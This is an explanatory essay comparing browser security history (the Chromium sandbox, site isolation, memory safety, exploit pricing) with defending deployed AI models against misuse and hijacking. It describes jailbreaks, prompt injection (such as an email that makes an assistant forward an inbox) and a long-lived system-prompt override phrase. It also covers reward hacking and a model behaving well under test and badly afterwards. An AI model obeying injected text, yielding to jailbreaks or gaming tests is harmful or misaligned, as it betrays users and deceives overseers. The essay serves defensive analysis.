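# What browser security history teaches about defending deployed AI models against persistent attackers

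## Background: how browsers and AI models are attacked

A web browser fetches pages from other people's computers and displays them. A large language model takes in text, and often images or files, and writes text in reply. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deploy their models by running them on their own servers and letting the public send requests, directly or through other companies' products. Browsers and deployed models both serve enormous numbers of people and have to handle input from strangers, some of whom want to do harm.

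Browser makers have faced persistent attackers for decades. At first they mostly fixed security flaws one at a time, as people found them. In 2008 they began to build browsers on the assumption that some attacks would succeed, and tried to limit what an attacker could do next. Model developers now face similar attackers, but how much of the browser makers' experience they can use depends a good deal on who is attacking whom.

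### Why strangers can reach both systems

Visiting a website means running code that its owner supplies. The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, distinguishes in its threat model between passive content, such as images and fonts, and active content, such as JavaScript, which the browser executes on the visitor's computer. Almost anybody can own a site. In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Reis's *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* assumed an attacker with a domain name, a valid certificate and a server, and put their total price at about $5.

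The browser is supposed to keep that code away from the visitor's files and from other sites' data. But it is a large program, so it contains errors. Every browser had at some point contained a bug that let a malicious site compromise a visitor's computer, according to Reis, Barth and Pizano in *Browser Security*, a 2009 article on the Google Chrome team's methods. One such bug could be enough for an attacker to steal files or install malware, because most browsers of the time ran as a single block with all the user's permissions. Chromium, the open-source project beneath Chrome, moved the renderer (the part that reads and displays pages) into a sandbox, which limits what a program can access even after an attacker controls it.

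AI models are exposed to attack through language, because they have to interpret whatever anyone types. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A company that builds a product on a model writes a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, and the software adds the user's text to it. If the model looks up a web page, that text is added too. Nothing reliably separates the instructions from the data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text entered into a website's form runs as a command on its database.

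Browser engineers can usually say exactly when a page has broken the rules, for example by reading memory that belongs to another program. Model developers lack this advantage because a medical student and a poisoner may use identical words to ask how a toxin acts on the body.

### The words for an attack and its repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its maker forbids. One case from November 2026 was a flaw in Chrome's code for handling XML, a text format for structured data, that made the browser keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case a web page that triggers the error and runs the attacker's code. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has published a fix. In *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This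 Year*, Kovacs (2026) counts the XML flaw as Chrome's eighth zero-day that year.

A *patch* is a software update that fixes a flaw. Google learned of this flaw on 6 November and released a patch on 9 November, according to the Japanese trade press (Security NEXT's *「Chrome」にセキュリティアップデート* (2026)). The patch protected users only once it was installed, and Google expected the rollout to take days or weeks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 24 November to act, according to the public vulnerability tracker entry *CVE-2026-125350* (Intruder, 2026).

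Far more vulnerabilities exist than known zero-days. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the September release notice for Chrome 153, announced 230 security fixes in one version, compared with eight exploited zero-days in more than ten months. Google also warned in the notice that it might withhold details of the bugs until most users had updated, since a published description helps attackers target those who have not.

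Google said, in wording that Intruder reproduces, that the XML flaw let an attacker run code "inside the sandbox". An earlier zero-day in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, did the same, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)*. An attacker with either exploit still needed a way out of the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. Security engineers call several exploits used in sequence an *exploit chain*.

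Attacks on models have their own terms:

- A *jailbreak* is input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. (A *safeguard* is any measure against harmful help, in the model or around it.) Someone who disguises a request for nerve-agent instructions as something innocent, and gets the instructions, has jailbroken the model.
- A *universal jailbreak* works on most requests in a harmful field. The same disguise would then serve for nearly every question on the way to the weapon.
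- *Prompt injection* means instructions, hidden in content a model reads, that turn it against the user it is working for. An incoming email might carry text that makes the user's assistant forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger.
- A *classifier* is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or internal signals as allowed or not. One might check each answer for weapon instructions and stop it before the user sees the rest.

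Authors use the term "prompt injection" differently. Vassilev and colleagues also apply it to some attacks by the user, and call the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful to a defender because the two attacks have different culprits and victims.

### Misuse and hijacking

In *misuse*, the user is the attacker and may use a jailbreak to get a harmful answer. In *hijacking*, a third party uses prompt injection to attack the user through content that the model reads. Hijacking is much more like a browser attack, because in both cases the user's software processes something an attacker wrote, and the attacker gains some of the user's access. The user and the developer both want to prevent this, so the developer can restrict the software on the user's behalf.

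In misuse, the user is trying to defeat the safeguards and puts other people at risk, so the defender can't rely on the user as an ally. Browser makers rarely had to protect other people from the browser's own user, and a bank watching for fraud by its account holders is perhaps a closer comparison. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues kept three kinds of attacker goal from their taxonomy of older, predictive AI systems (making a system unavailable, corrupting its output and extracting private information) and added a fourth, "misuse enablement".

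| | Attack through a browser | Hijacking of a model | Misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Owner of a malicious page | Author of a page, email or file the model reads | The user |
| Victim | The visitor | The user | People outside the conversation |
| Vulnerability | Programming error, often in memory handling | The model confuses data with instructions | The safeguards miss some harmful requests |
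| Exploit | Crafted page | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
| Patch | Corrected code on every user's computer | Retrained model or new check on the developer's servers | Retrained model or new classifier on the developer's servers |
| Containment | Sandbox around the renderer | Limits on what the model can read and do | Very little: nobody can recall an answer |

The bottom row matters most for design. W3C accepts that the browser processes that handle web content can be compromised, and describes them as valuable because they limit what an attacker can do afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues give similar advice for models. Because current models fall so easily to direct attacks, they recommend building the surrounding system as if the model will produce malicious output whenever malicious people can reach it. Developers can apply this to an *agent*, a model that takes actions such as clicking,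 buying or running code, by withholding access or requiring confirmation. The advice has little obvious application to a chatbot that has just explained how to culture a pathogen.

Some cases fall into both categories. A user who directs an agent to break into other people's computers is misusing it, but the harm comes from the agent's actions, so limiting those actions would help.

### The persistent attacker

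Many tests of a model's safeguards measure how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. A low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring against a *persistent attacker*, who keeps trying, learns from each failure and changes method.

If a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting past it. If attempts were independent, someone who tried *n* times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts will do better than this, one who repeats a bad idea may fail every time, and a developer who notices the failures can close the account long before the 500th attempt. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find, and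 that any evaluation describes a model only at one moment.

Persistent attackers also work differently against the two systems. Anyone can download a browser and test an exploit in private until it works, without the maker seeing the failed attempts. An attacker on a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer's servers, which gives the developer an advantage. That advantage is limited because anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose files are public, outside its developer's control, and some attacks that work on open-weight models also work on closed ones.

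### Three factors of harm

Reis and colleagues divided the danger to browser users into three factors and described how Chrome reduced each. The severity of a vulnerability is how much damage an attacker can do with it, which Chrome limited with a sandbox. The window of vulnerability is how long users run a version with an exploitable flaw. Chrome shortened this window by checking for updates every five hours and installing each new version alongside the old one, so users got it the next time they started the browser, without waiting for it to install. The frequency of exposure is how often users encounter malicious content, which Chrome lowered by warning users before they visited a site on a list of known malicious sites.

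They wrote that the benefits of the three multiply. If that is literally true, halving each factor would cut the harm to an eighth. They did not measure that product, and the factors probably influence one another. Their stated aim was to make attacks hard enough that attackers would stop targeting the browser, in which case less severe flaws would also lead to fewer attacks. The three factors still work well as a checklist, mainly because only the second is about fixing bugs faster.

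Severity carries over easily to models, as the harm that an answer or a hijacked action can do. The window carries over too, and the early record of models on it is poor. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that one short, widely known phrase defeated the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Its sources are an internet-meme encyclopedia and a news report about OpenAI's countermeasure, so the figure is better read as how long the trick was in circulation than as a measured success rate. The gap between those 22 months and Chrome's three days in November 2026 is very large, although the two are not quite comparable, because Chrome's figure runs from the report to the patch and leaves out however long attackers had already been using the flaw.

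The frequency of attacks depends on different things in hijacking and misuse. A developer can lower a user's exposure to hijacking by keeping an agent away from untrusted pages. In misuse, the attacker seeks out the model, so a warning page would not help. The frequency then depends on how many attackers there are and how many attempts each can make.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, which appeared in January 2025, makes the general comparison at length. Its four authors, among them the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, work at the Mila institute in Montreal and the University of Technology Sydney. Their subject is safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests. Williams-King and colleagues regard it as an arms race in which developers patch each attack and leave similar ones open. They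 claim six parallels:

1. Prompt injection is like memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites a program's memory. In both, the system fails to keep data apart from commands.
2. The search for jailbreaks is like the search for zero-days. A defender cannot stay ahead while new attacks cost far less than new defences.
3. Safety fine-tuning is like security on the internet's routing system: engineers added both late, to a design that was not made for them, and gaps remain.
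4. Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is like a network operator announcing false routes to attract traffic.
5. An attacker or a rogue model can behave well under test and badly afterwards, as some malware does when it detects an analyst's virtual machine.
6. Where failure would be catastrophic, engineers need formal methods, meaning mathematical guarantees about what a system can do.

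From these they predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences, and that keeping control of a model and specifying its goals will stay difficult. The fourth parallel and much of the fifth concern a model that misbehaves by itself, which is a different problem from an outside attack.

The first parallel seems the most solid. Vassilev and colleagues reach the same diagnosis using a different example, SQL injection. The second parallel depends on prices, and the evidence for it is thin and ageing. It consists of lists of working jailbreaks on blogs and a 2024 comparison of nine attacks and four defences, which found the defences "generally ineffective". That may well have been accurate for the models of 2024, but it doesn't establish what an attack costs against a model with newer safeguards.

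Williams-King and colleagues mostly favour remedies that remove a class of flaw altogether. They note that memory errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities after decades of attempts to secure the languages that permit them, and that programmers can avoid most of these errors by using a different language. Browser makers made a lot of progress without eliminating memory errors. The XML flaw of November 2026 was one such error, found about 18 years after Chromium introduced its sandbox, and it let the attacker run code inside that sandbox. The paper comes closest to the browser makers' approach under its third parallel, where Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can build a secure virtual layer on top of an insecure network when redesigning it is impractical.

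## How browsers moved from patching bugs to containing them

### One program with all the user's permissions

NCSA Mosaic, released in 1993, ran as a single program with a single set of permissions. Most browsers still followed that design fifteen years later. Barth and colleagues listed Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 as examples. In this design, the code that decoded images from untrusted websites ran in the same program as the code that saved files and stored passwords, so the operating system could not give the two different permissions.

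Every part of a browser typically had all the user's permissions, so it hardly mattered to an attacker which part had a flaw. Internet Explorer had a partial defence on Windows Vista, a "protected mode" that stopped the browser from changing the user's files, but an attacker could still read the files and send them elsewhere.

The makers of these browsers could fix flaws quickly once they heard of them, but until the fix arrived, users had almost no protection.

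### Chromium's renderer and browser kernel

Chromium split the browser into two processes. A process is a running program with its own memory and permissions, which the operating system enforces. The renderer did most of the work of interpreting untrusted web content, which included parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript. The other process, the *browser kernel*, handled the cookies, the password database, the network connections and the windows on the screen. The kernel was still large, with about 700,000 lines of code to the renderer's 1,000,000, but most of the parsing code, which had historically caused the most trouble, was in the renderer.

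The renderer's sandbox at first relied on Windows features. Each Windows process has a security token, which the operating system checks whenever the process tries to open a file or another protected object. Chromium gave the renderer a token that fails almost every such check. It also restricted the renderer's ability to start other processes or use the clipboard.

A renderer with so few permissions has to send the browser kernel a message whenever it needs something from outside. The kernel applies a fairly simple check to each kind of request:

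- To load a page, the renderer sends an address. The kernel fetches ordinary web addresses but refuses, for nearly all renderers, addresses that point to files on the user's own disk.
- To show a page, the renderer draws a picture in memory, and the kernel copies it into the part of the window reserved for content.
- Keystrokes go to the kernel first. It passes them on only when the user is typing into the page, so an attacker who controls the renderer can't record what the user types elsewhere.
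- To upload a file, the user picks it in a dialog box that the kernel displays. The kernel treats that choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file and no other.
- Downloads go into one designated folder, and the kernel blocks certain file names that Windows handles specially.

Barth and colleagues applied this division even to the icons that websites supply for the address bar. The kernel downloads the icon but doesn't decode it. It sends the image to a renderer, which decodes it and returns plain pixels. This extra step means that a flaw in the image decoder cannot give an attacker control of the kernel.

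The paper's threat model is probably its most important part for a defender of any other system. It assumes the attacker has a website, a way of getting people to visit it (Barth and two colleagues had once attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50) and a working exploit for an unpatched flaw that runs the attacker's code. A design passes only if it still stops this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or reading the user's files, so a design that depends on having no exploitable flaws fails.

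### The test on past flaws

To estimate how much the division would help, Barth and colleagues examined every security flaw that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They asked which part of Chromium each flaw would have been in if Chromium had had the same flaw.

| Where the flaw would have been | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run code |
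|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

Of the 54 flaws that allowed code execution, 38 (about 70%) were in the renderer, and the sandbox would have mitigated them. The other 49 renderer flaws gave the attacker less, such as the address of the user's previous page, and the sandbox was not mainly designed to stop those.

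This was an analysis on paper by people who had worked on the design. They assumed that the sandbox would hold, and they counted only disclosed flaws, which each company reported in its own way. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that counting vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure, but the result is still a useful rough estimate of how the dangerous flaws were distributed.

Eight of the 11 code-execution flaws in the browser kernel arose because the browser passed unchecked input to the operating system. A browser eventually has to call the operating system, so Barth and colleagues concluded that sandboxing more components would not have helped much with these eight.

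A flaw discovered in Chromium after the sandbox was built, and fixed before the first public beta, shows how the design works. An error in the library that reads XML let a malicious page request content from another website or a file on the user's disk. The renderer passed on these requests without checking them. The kernel refused the request for the file, as it would any such request from a renderer, but fetched the page from the other website. The design therefore protected the user's files from a flaw nobody had anticipated, but it did not protect the user's data on other websites.

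### What the 2008 design left out

Chromium's developers let plug-ins, such as Adobe's Flash Player, run outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. They did this to avoid breaking sites that relied on Flash, which used the microphone and webcam and wrote to the disk. An attacker with an exploit for a plug-in could still install malware. Browser makers eventually solved most of this problem by removing plug-ins.

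The design also gave websites no additional protection from each other. Browsers have long enforced the *same-origin policy*, which normally stops websites from reading each other's data. Chromium relied on the renderer to enforce this policy, so an attacker who took over a renderer could act as any website, collect the user's cookies for every site and read every saved password. This was a serious omission for people whose email and bank accounts were online.

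Barth and colleagues accepted both gaps to preserve compatibility. Several research browsers of the time separated websites much more strictly, but many existing sites did not work in them. Chromium passed 99% of a set of 10,115 compatibility tests, and its developers manually visited the 500 most popular websites to fix whatever failed. The choice seems reasonable, since a safer browser can't protect people who abandon it because their webmail is broken, but the gaps took more than a decade to repair.

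### Spectre and the separation of websites

By the late 2010s, all the major browsers ran several renderers in sandboxes, but a single renderer could still hold content from several websites. When a page embedded a frame from another site, as news sites do with advertisements, the frame usually shared a process with the page around it. An attacker's page could embed a page from the victim's bank in the same way, unless the bank blocked embedding.

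Google's engineers had been working on separating websites for several years when the company's Project Zero team disclosed Spectre in January 2018. Spectre exploits the way most processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. By timing various operations, code can use those traces to work out values it isn't allowed to read. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) concludes that untrustworthy code may be able to read any memory in its own process.

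Spectre made the matter urgent because the attack needed no bug in the browser. Browser makers could not patch it in the usual way, and processor makers were unlikely to give up a feature that made their chips much faster. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the first defenses. Browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages and disabled a feature that could serve as a precise clock. These changes inconvenienced legitimate applications, such as the design program AutoCAD, and attackers could still build a clock in other ways or amplify the effect until a coarse clock was enough. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block the known forms of the attack, but new variants kept appearing, and some of these changes slowed certain workloads by up to 15%. Chrome's JavaScript team eventually concluded that the approach was impractical.

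Site isolation starts from the assumption that the attack will succeed within a process, and removes the data worth stealing from that process. Reis and colleagues describe several parts that have to work together:

1. Each renderer process handles documents from one site only. A "site" here is the protocol plus the registered domain, so maps.google.co.uk and google.co.uk count as the same site.
2. If a page embeds a frame from another site, the frame runs in a different process. The browser assembles the page on the screen from the separate pieces.
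3. A filter keeps other sites' data out of the process. Without it, a malicious page could request the user's bank records as if they were an image. The image would fail to display, but the records would by then be in the attacker's process. The filter recognises HTML and two common data formats, JSON and XML, and stops them before they arrive.
4. The privileged part of the browser remembers which site each renderer belongs to. If a renderer asks for another site's cookies or passwords, the browser refuses. It can also shut the renderer down, since one that was working properly would not have asked.

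Spectre only lets an attacker read memory, so the first three are enough against it. The fourth is for an attacker who has taken over the renderer completely and can send false messages to the rest of the browser. Chrome 63 offered companies an experimental version of site isolation, and in July 2018 Google announced that Chrome 67 had turned it on for 99% of desktop users, keeping 1% back for comparison. At first it protected people mainly against Spectre. Chrome 76 added further checks against hijacked renderers in 2019, according to Reis and colleagues, about eleven years after Barth and colleagues had described the gap.

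The earlier defences tried to block each known method of attack. They hurt legitimate users and kept falling behind new attacks. Containment through site isolation took a lot of work to build, but once it was in place, Chrome's developers could drop some of those defences. They restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes.

### What site isolation cost

The project took five years, and about 350 people added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. Much of this work was needed because developers had written older browser code assuming that all the frames of a page were in the same process. Even the page search command had to be rewritten to collect results from several processes without revealing to one site whether a word appeared in another site's frame.

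Reis and colleagues measured the burden on users by comparing two equal groups of people using Chrome on Windows for two weeks in October 2018.

| | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
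| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process was smaller. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, partly because Chrome keeps a spare renderer ready so that the user doesn't have to wait for one to start. Going back to an earlier page became noticeably slower in relative terms, because the page often loads from the computer's own storage, with no network delay to hide the extra work.

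Existing websites mostly kept working. Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of bugs in the implementation and had fixed most of them by the time they wrote, and no report was serious enough to make them turn the feature off. But they achieved this by leaving some things unprotected:

- They separated sites instead of the finer units, called origins, that the same-origin policy uses. Up to 13.4% of page loads involved a feature that is incompatible with the finer division. As a result, two subdomains of one site can still share a process.
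- The filter blocks a response only if the content matches its label. A filter that trusted labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, many of them harmless files with the wrong label. The more careful filter blocks less than 1%, and lets some sensitive data through.
- Images and video from other sites stay in the renderer. Reis and colleagues knew of 14 bugs that let an attacker steal such content.
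- Phones had too little memory, so site isolation covered only desktop and laptop computers at first.

They found 94 flaws from 2014 to 2018 that let one website get at another's content, and argue that site isolation mitigates such flaws by design, within the limits above. Reports of such flaws fell from nine in the six months before site isolation launched to two in the six months after, and it mitigated those two as well. The numbers are small, and researchers may have lost interest in looking for flaws that no longer achieved much, though that would also be a sort of success.

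### When more processes became too expensive

Separate processes had been Chrome's main means of containment for a decade, but by about 2020 its developers thought they were nearing the limits of that approach. Chromium's *Memory safety* explains that a process is the smallest unit the operating system can isolate, and that each one uses memory. On Android phones, extra processes cause the system to close other apps and tabs much more often. Giving every site its own network process would have made flaws in the networking code much less severe, but it would have required too many processes. The developers wrote that all their work on isolation had allowed them "just" to stay ahead of attackers. Google's *An update on Memory Safety in Chrome* (2021) said that the company could no longer rely solely on sandboxing, site isolation and automated bug-hunting to defeat real attacks.

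They also knew that around 70% of 912 serious bugs since 2015 were memory errors, which are easy to make in C++, the language of most of Chrome. Half of those were *use-after-free* errors, the kind behind the XML flaw of November 2026. An attacker who can place something else in the released memory before the program uses it again can often take control of the program. Chromium's developers decided that eliminating such bugs at the source would now take fewer resources than containing them all. This was a partial return to prevention, but they now aimed to eliminate whole classes of bug instead of fixing one bug at a time.

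Chromium had already adopted the Rule of 2, a guideline for new code that Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to combine at most two of the following: input from an untrustworthy source, a language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. Code that decodes images from the web in C++ therefore has to run in a sandbox. Code that handles untrustworthy data with high privilege has to be written in a safe language, or a sandboxed process has to convert the data into a much simpler format first. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve new code that combines all three. The rule has exceptions for a few well-tested components, and some older code breaks it. Chromium gives the example of the networking process on Windows, which is written in C++, handles data from anyone on the internet and does not run in a sandbox by default.

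In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error. Chromium has replaced its C++ JSON parser with one written in Rust, which it can now safely run with high privilege. Rewriting the rest of a browser with millions of lines of C++ is a much larger job, so Google also looked for ways to make the existing code safer.

MiraclePtr is Google's protection against use-after-free errors in existing C++ code. It counts the remaining references to each piece of memory. If the program releases memory that something still refers to, Chrome overwrites that memory and holds it back from reuse, so a mistaken use typically crashes the program without helping the attacker. Google's *Use-after-freedom* (2022) reports that its engineers converted more than 15,000 pointers for the launch in Chrome 102, and predicts that the change would protect against about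 half of these errors in the browser's main process. Google's *MiraclePtr* (2024) reports that it protected against 57% of 168 reported flaws, a count that excludes flaws in sandboxed renderers, which MiraclePtr did not yet cover. MiraclePtr increased the main process's memory use by 5.5–8% on desktop computers.

The crashes also revealed bugs that nobody had reported. Google found and fixed one such flaw in Chrome 105. Several months later, its threat analysts discovered attackers exploiting the same flaw in another company's Chromium-based browser, which did not yet include the fix.

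**The V8 sandbox.** Neither MiraclePtr nor Rust does much for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where attackers were having the most success. The V8 developers reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 had begun with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% had begun in V8. The engine translates a page's JavaScript into machine code as the page runs. Its typical flaw is a logic error that causes it to leave a necessary safety check out of that machine code. A Rust compiler can check the engine's own code, but not the code that the engine generates. So switching to a different language, the remedy that Williams-King and colleagues favour for memory errors, would not prevent V8's typical flaw.

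V8's developers went back to containment, this time inside a single process. They reserved a large region of address space, currently one terabyte, for JavaScript objects. Objects in the region store distances from its start instead of full memory addresses, so even a corrupted value points somewhere inside it. They reach anything outside through a table that the attacker cannot alter. These changes slow typical workloads by only about 1%, which is much less overhead than a new process would add.

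They also made the boundary easy to test. They assume that an attacker can already read and change everything inside the region, and a special version of V8 gives testers that same power, so researchers can look for ways out without first finding a way in. According to OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), the typical attack through V8 now needs three flaws: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in the sandbox around the renderer. The slides leave open how hard the second flaw is to find. V8's developers described the version in Chrome 123 as a sort of "beta" and said that a number of issues remained before it became a strong boundary. Cloudflare has found the V8 sandbox worth using on the servers that run its customers' code, according to its *Safe in the sandbox*.

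### Fewer known attacks through browsers

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reviews the 90 zero-days that Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracked in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022. Operating systems accounted for 44%, and business products such as firewalls for 48%.

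Charrier and colleagues take the decline as a sign that browser hardening is working. They also caution that attackers have become better at hiding what they do, so Google may be seeing a smaller share of the attacks. Nobody can tell from these counts how much of the decline is due to each cause.

The figure is also hard to interpret because Charrier and colleagues count vulnerabilities, and an attack that starts in the browser may use several, including some from other categories. One chain they describe used a flaw in Chrome's renderer, another in the software for a phone's graphics chip and a third in the Linux kernel. If better sandboxes force attackers to add operating system flaws, the browser's share will fall even if the number of attacks through browsers stays the same. The overall count has also stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, so attackers seem to have moved to easier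 targets more than they have given up. The decline may also have stopped. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days in 2025, or at most eight, while Kovacs counted eight for Chrome alone by November 2026. The two counts may use different criteria, but they don't show a further fall. Attackers were already exploiting one of the eight, a use-after-free error in the code that handles page styles, when Google patched it in February, according to the notice that MalwareTips reproduces.

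The evidence about sandbox escapes is more persuasive because it concerns how attackers got out, not only how often anyone noticed. Some escapes in 2021 and 2023 worked against the browser's sandbox in general, but none of those that Charrier and colleagues identified in 2025 did. Each of the 2025 escapes depended on a particular component of the operating system or hardware: the way Windows refers to open objects, the part of Android that runs apps, or the graphics software for one make of chip. An exploit for one make of graphics chip doesn't work on a phone with another, so an attacker needs more exploits to reach the same number of people. The next section discusses the effect on prices.

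Chrome was partly at fault in these cases. In the Windows case, its messaging system passed along a special value without checking it properly. In one of the graphics cases, Google fixed the problem by making Chrome reject a sequence of commands that it had previously let through to the driver. Barth and colleagues identified much the same weakness in 2008, when eight of their eleven kernel flaws came from unchecked input to the operating system. A sandboxed program still has to communicate with more powerful software, and attackers have concentrated on that communication.

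Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on a product without this kind of containment. Samsung phones have a system service that scans the user's pictures. It decoded them with a C++ library, without a sandbox, and with access to every photo and video on the phone, so it had all three of the risks that the Rule of 2 says not to combine. Attackers sent malicious image files, apparently over WhatsApp. If the recipient downloaded one, a single flaw in the library was enough to give the attackers all those photos and videos.

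### Many more known bugs

These changes did not eliminate the bugs. On 20 October 2026, Google released Chrome 156 with 353 security fixes. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports that 163 of these were for memory-corruption bugs and 125 for use-after-free errors. Together they make up about 82% of the total. All six flaws that Google rated critical were memory errors. The 82% share is, if anything, higher than the 70% that Chromium's developers reported around 2020, although their figure covered only serious bugs.

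The release was large, but so were others around that time. *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) described an update two weeks earlier, and Google had announced 230 fixes in September. Together, the three releases contained 830 fixes in less than two months. Barth and colleagues had found 129 for three browsers in a year.

The number of fixes depends on how hard people look as well as on how many bugs there are, and people now look with the help of AI systems, some of which Google credits by name. The rise in fixes therefore doesn't show that Chrome has become less safe in proportion. A bug that Google fixes before anyone exploits it has done no harm, and Windows Forum's *Chrome 156 Security Update Fixes 353 Bugs* (2026) reported no known exploitation of any of the 353 at the time of release. The figures do show that Chrome's developers were not close to removing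 all memory errors when they turned to containment, and still aren't.

Containment also adds code that itself needs patching. One of the more serious flaws in the October release was a use-after-free error in the component that implements site isolation. Google paid $10,000 to the researcher who reported it.

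## What attacks cost and what they earn

Reis and colleagues wanted to make attacks on Chrome hard enough that attackers would go elsewhere. Whether attackers do depends partly on money, so a defender needs at least a rough idea of what an attack costs and earns. Brokers have published prices for browser exploits since 2015. Jailbreaks are much harder to price, partly because attackers have so many alternatives to them.

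### The break-even condition

For an attacker who wants money, an attack pays when

*n* × *p* × *v* > *F* + *n* × *c*

where

- *n* is the number of times the attacker can use the method before someone repairs the flaw,
- *p* is the chance that one use succeeds,
- *v* is what a success is worth to the attacker,
- *F* is the cost of finding or buying the method, and
- *c* is the cost of each use.

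Each use earns *p* × *v* on average and costs *c*. If *p* × *v* is less than *c*, the attacker loses money on every use. If it is more, the attacker breaks even after *F* ÷ (*p* × *v* − *c*) uses.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version, which multiplies profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) also subtracts the cost of keeping an exploit working and the cost of exposure, both of which the condition above leaves out. The condition also treats *n* as fixed, although an attacker with a secret exploit can choose to use it rarely to avoid notice.

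Suppose a spyware company buys a set of exploits for Chrome on phones for $3 million, the most that the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024. It charges clients $65,000 for each phone it gets into. The Israeli company NSO Group charged that rate for ten phones in 2016, before a $500,000 installation fee, according to a leaked price list in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that AI agents largely researched. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and each attempt costs $2,500 in servers, fake websites and staff time. Each attempt then brings in an average of $32,500, or $30,000 after costs, so the company recovers its $3 million after 100 attempts. If Google fixes one of the flaws after 60 attempts and the exploits stop working, the company loses $1.2 million.

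Suppose a fraudster wants a hosted model to write fake login pages, which it normally refuses to do. Finding a jailbreak takes two days of work, worth $500. Each request then costs 50 cents, including a share of the cost of replacing accounts that the developer closes. Half the requests succeed, and each success produces a page worth $6. The average request therefore brings in $3, for a profit of $2.50, so the fraudster recovers the $500 after 200 requests.

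All the figures in the jailbreak example are invented, as are the success rate and running costs in the browser example. They illustrate how little we can learn from the cost of finding a method alone. The jailbreak is 6,000 times cheaper than the exploits, but the attacker has to use it twice as many times to recover its cost, because each success earns so little.

### What each defence changes

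| Term | Defences in browsers | Defences in deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, cost of the method | Memory-safe code; a sandbox that makes a second exploit necessary | Training and classifiers that stop the methods already known |
| *n*, uses before repair | Automatic updates | A new classifier or retrained model on the developer's servers |
| *p*, chance of success | Warnings about malicious sites | Classifiers that catch some of the attempts |
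| *v*, value of a success | Site isolation, which leaves less to steal | Limits on what an agent can read and do |
| *c*, cost of each use | Very little | Closing accounts; identity checks |

A sandbox lowers *v* for attackers who settle for control of the renderer, because they gain less from the attack. Attackers who want control of the whole computer have to find or buy another exploit, which raises *F*.

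An attacker who spends *F* to find a method and uses it *n* times before the developer fixes the flaw has to recover *F* ÷ *n* on each use. Halving *n* doubles that amount, just as doubling *F* would, and is often easier for a developer who runs the model on its own servers.

Browsers and deployed AI models differ most in how much each use of an attack costs. Barth and colleagues found that visitors are so cheap to attract that a mass attack through the browser costs almost nothing per victim, and browser makers can do little about that. A model developer can make every attempt more expensive because it controls the accounts.

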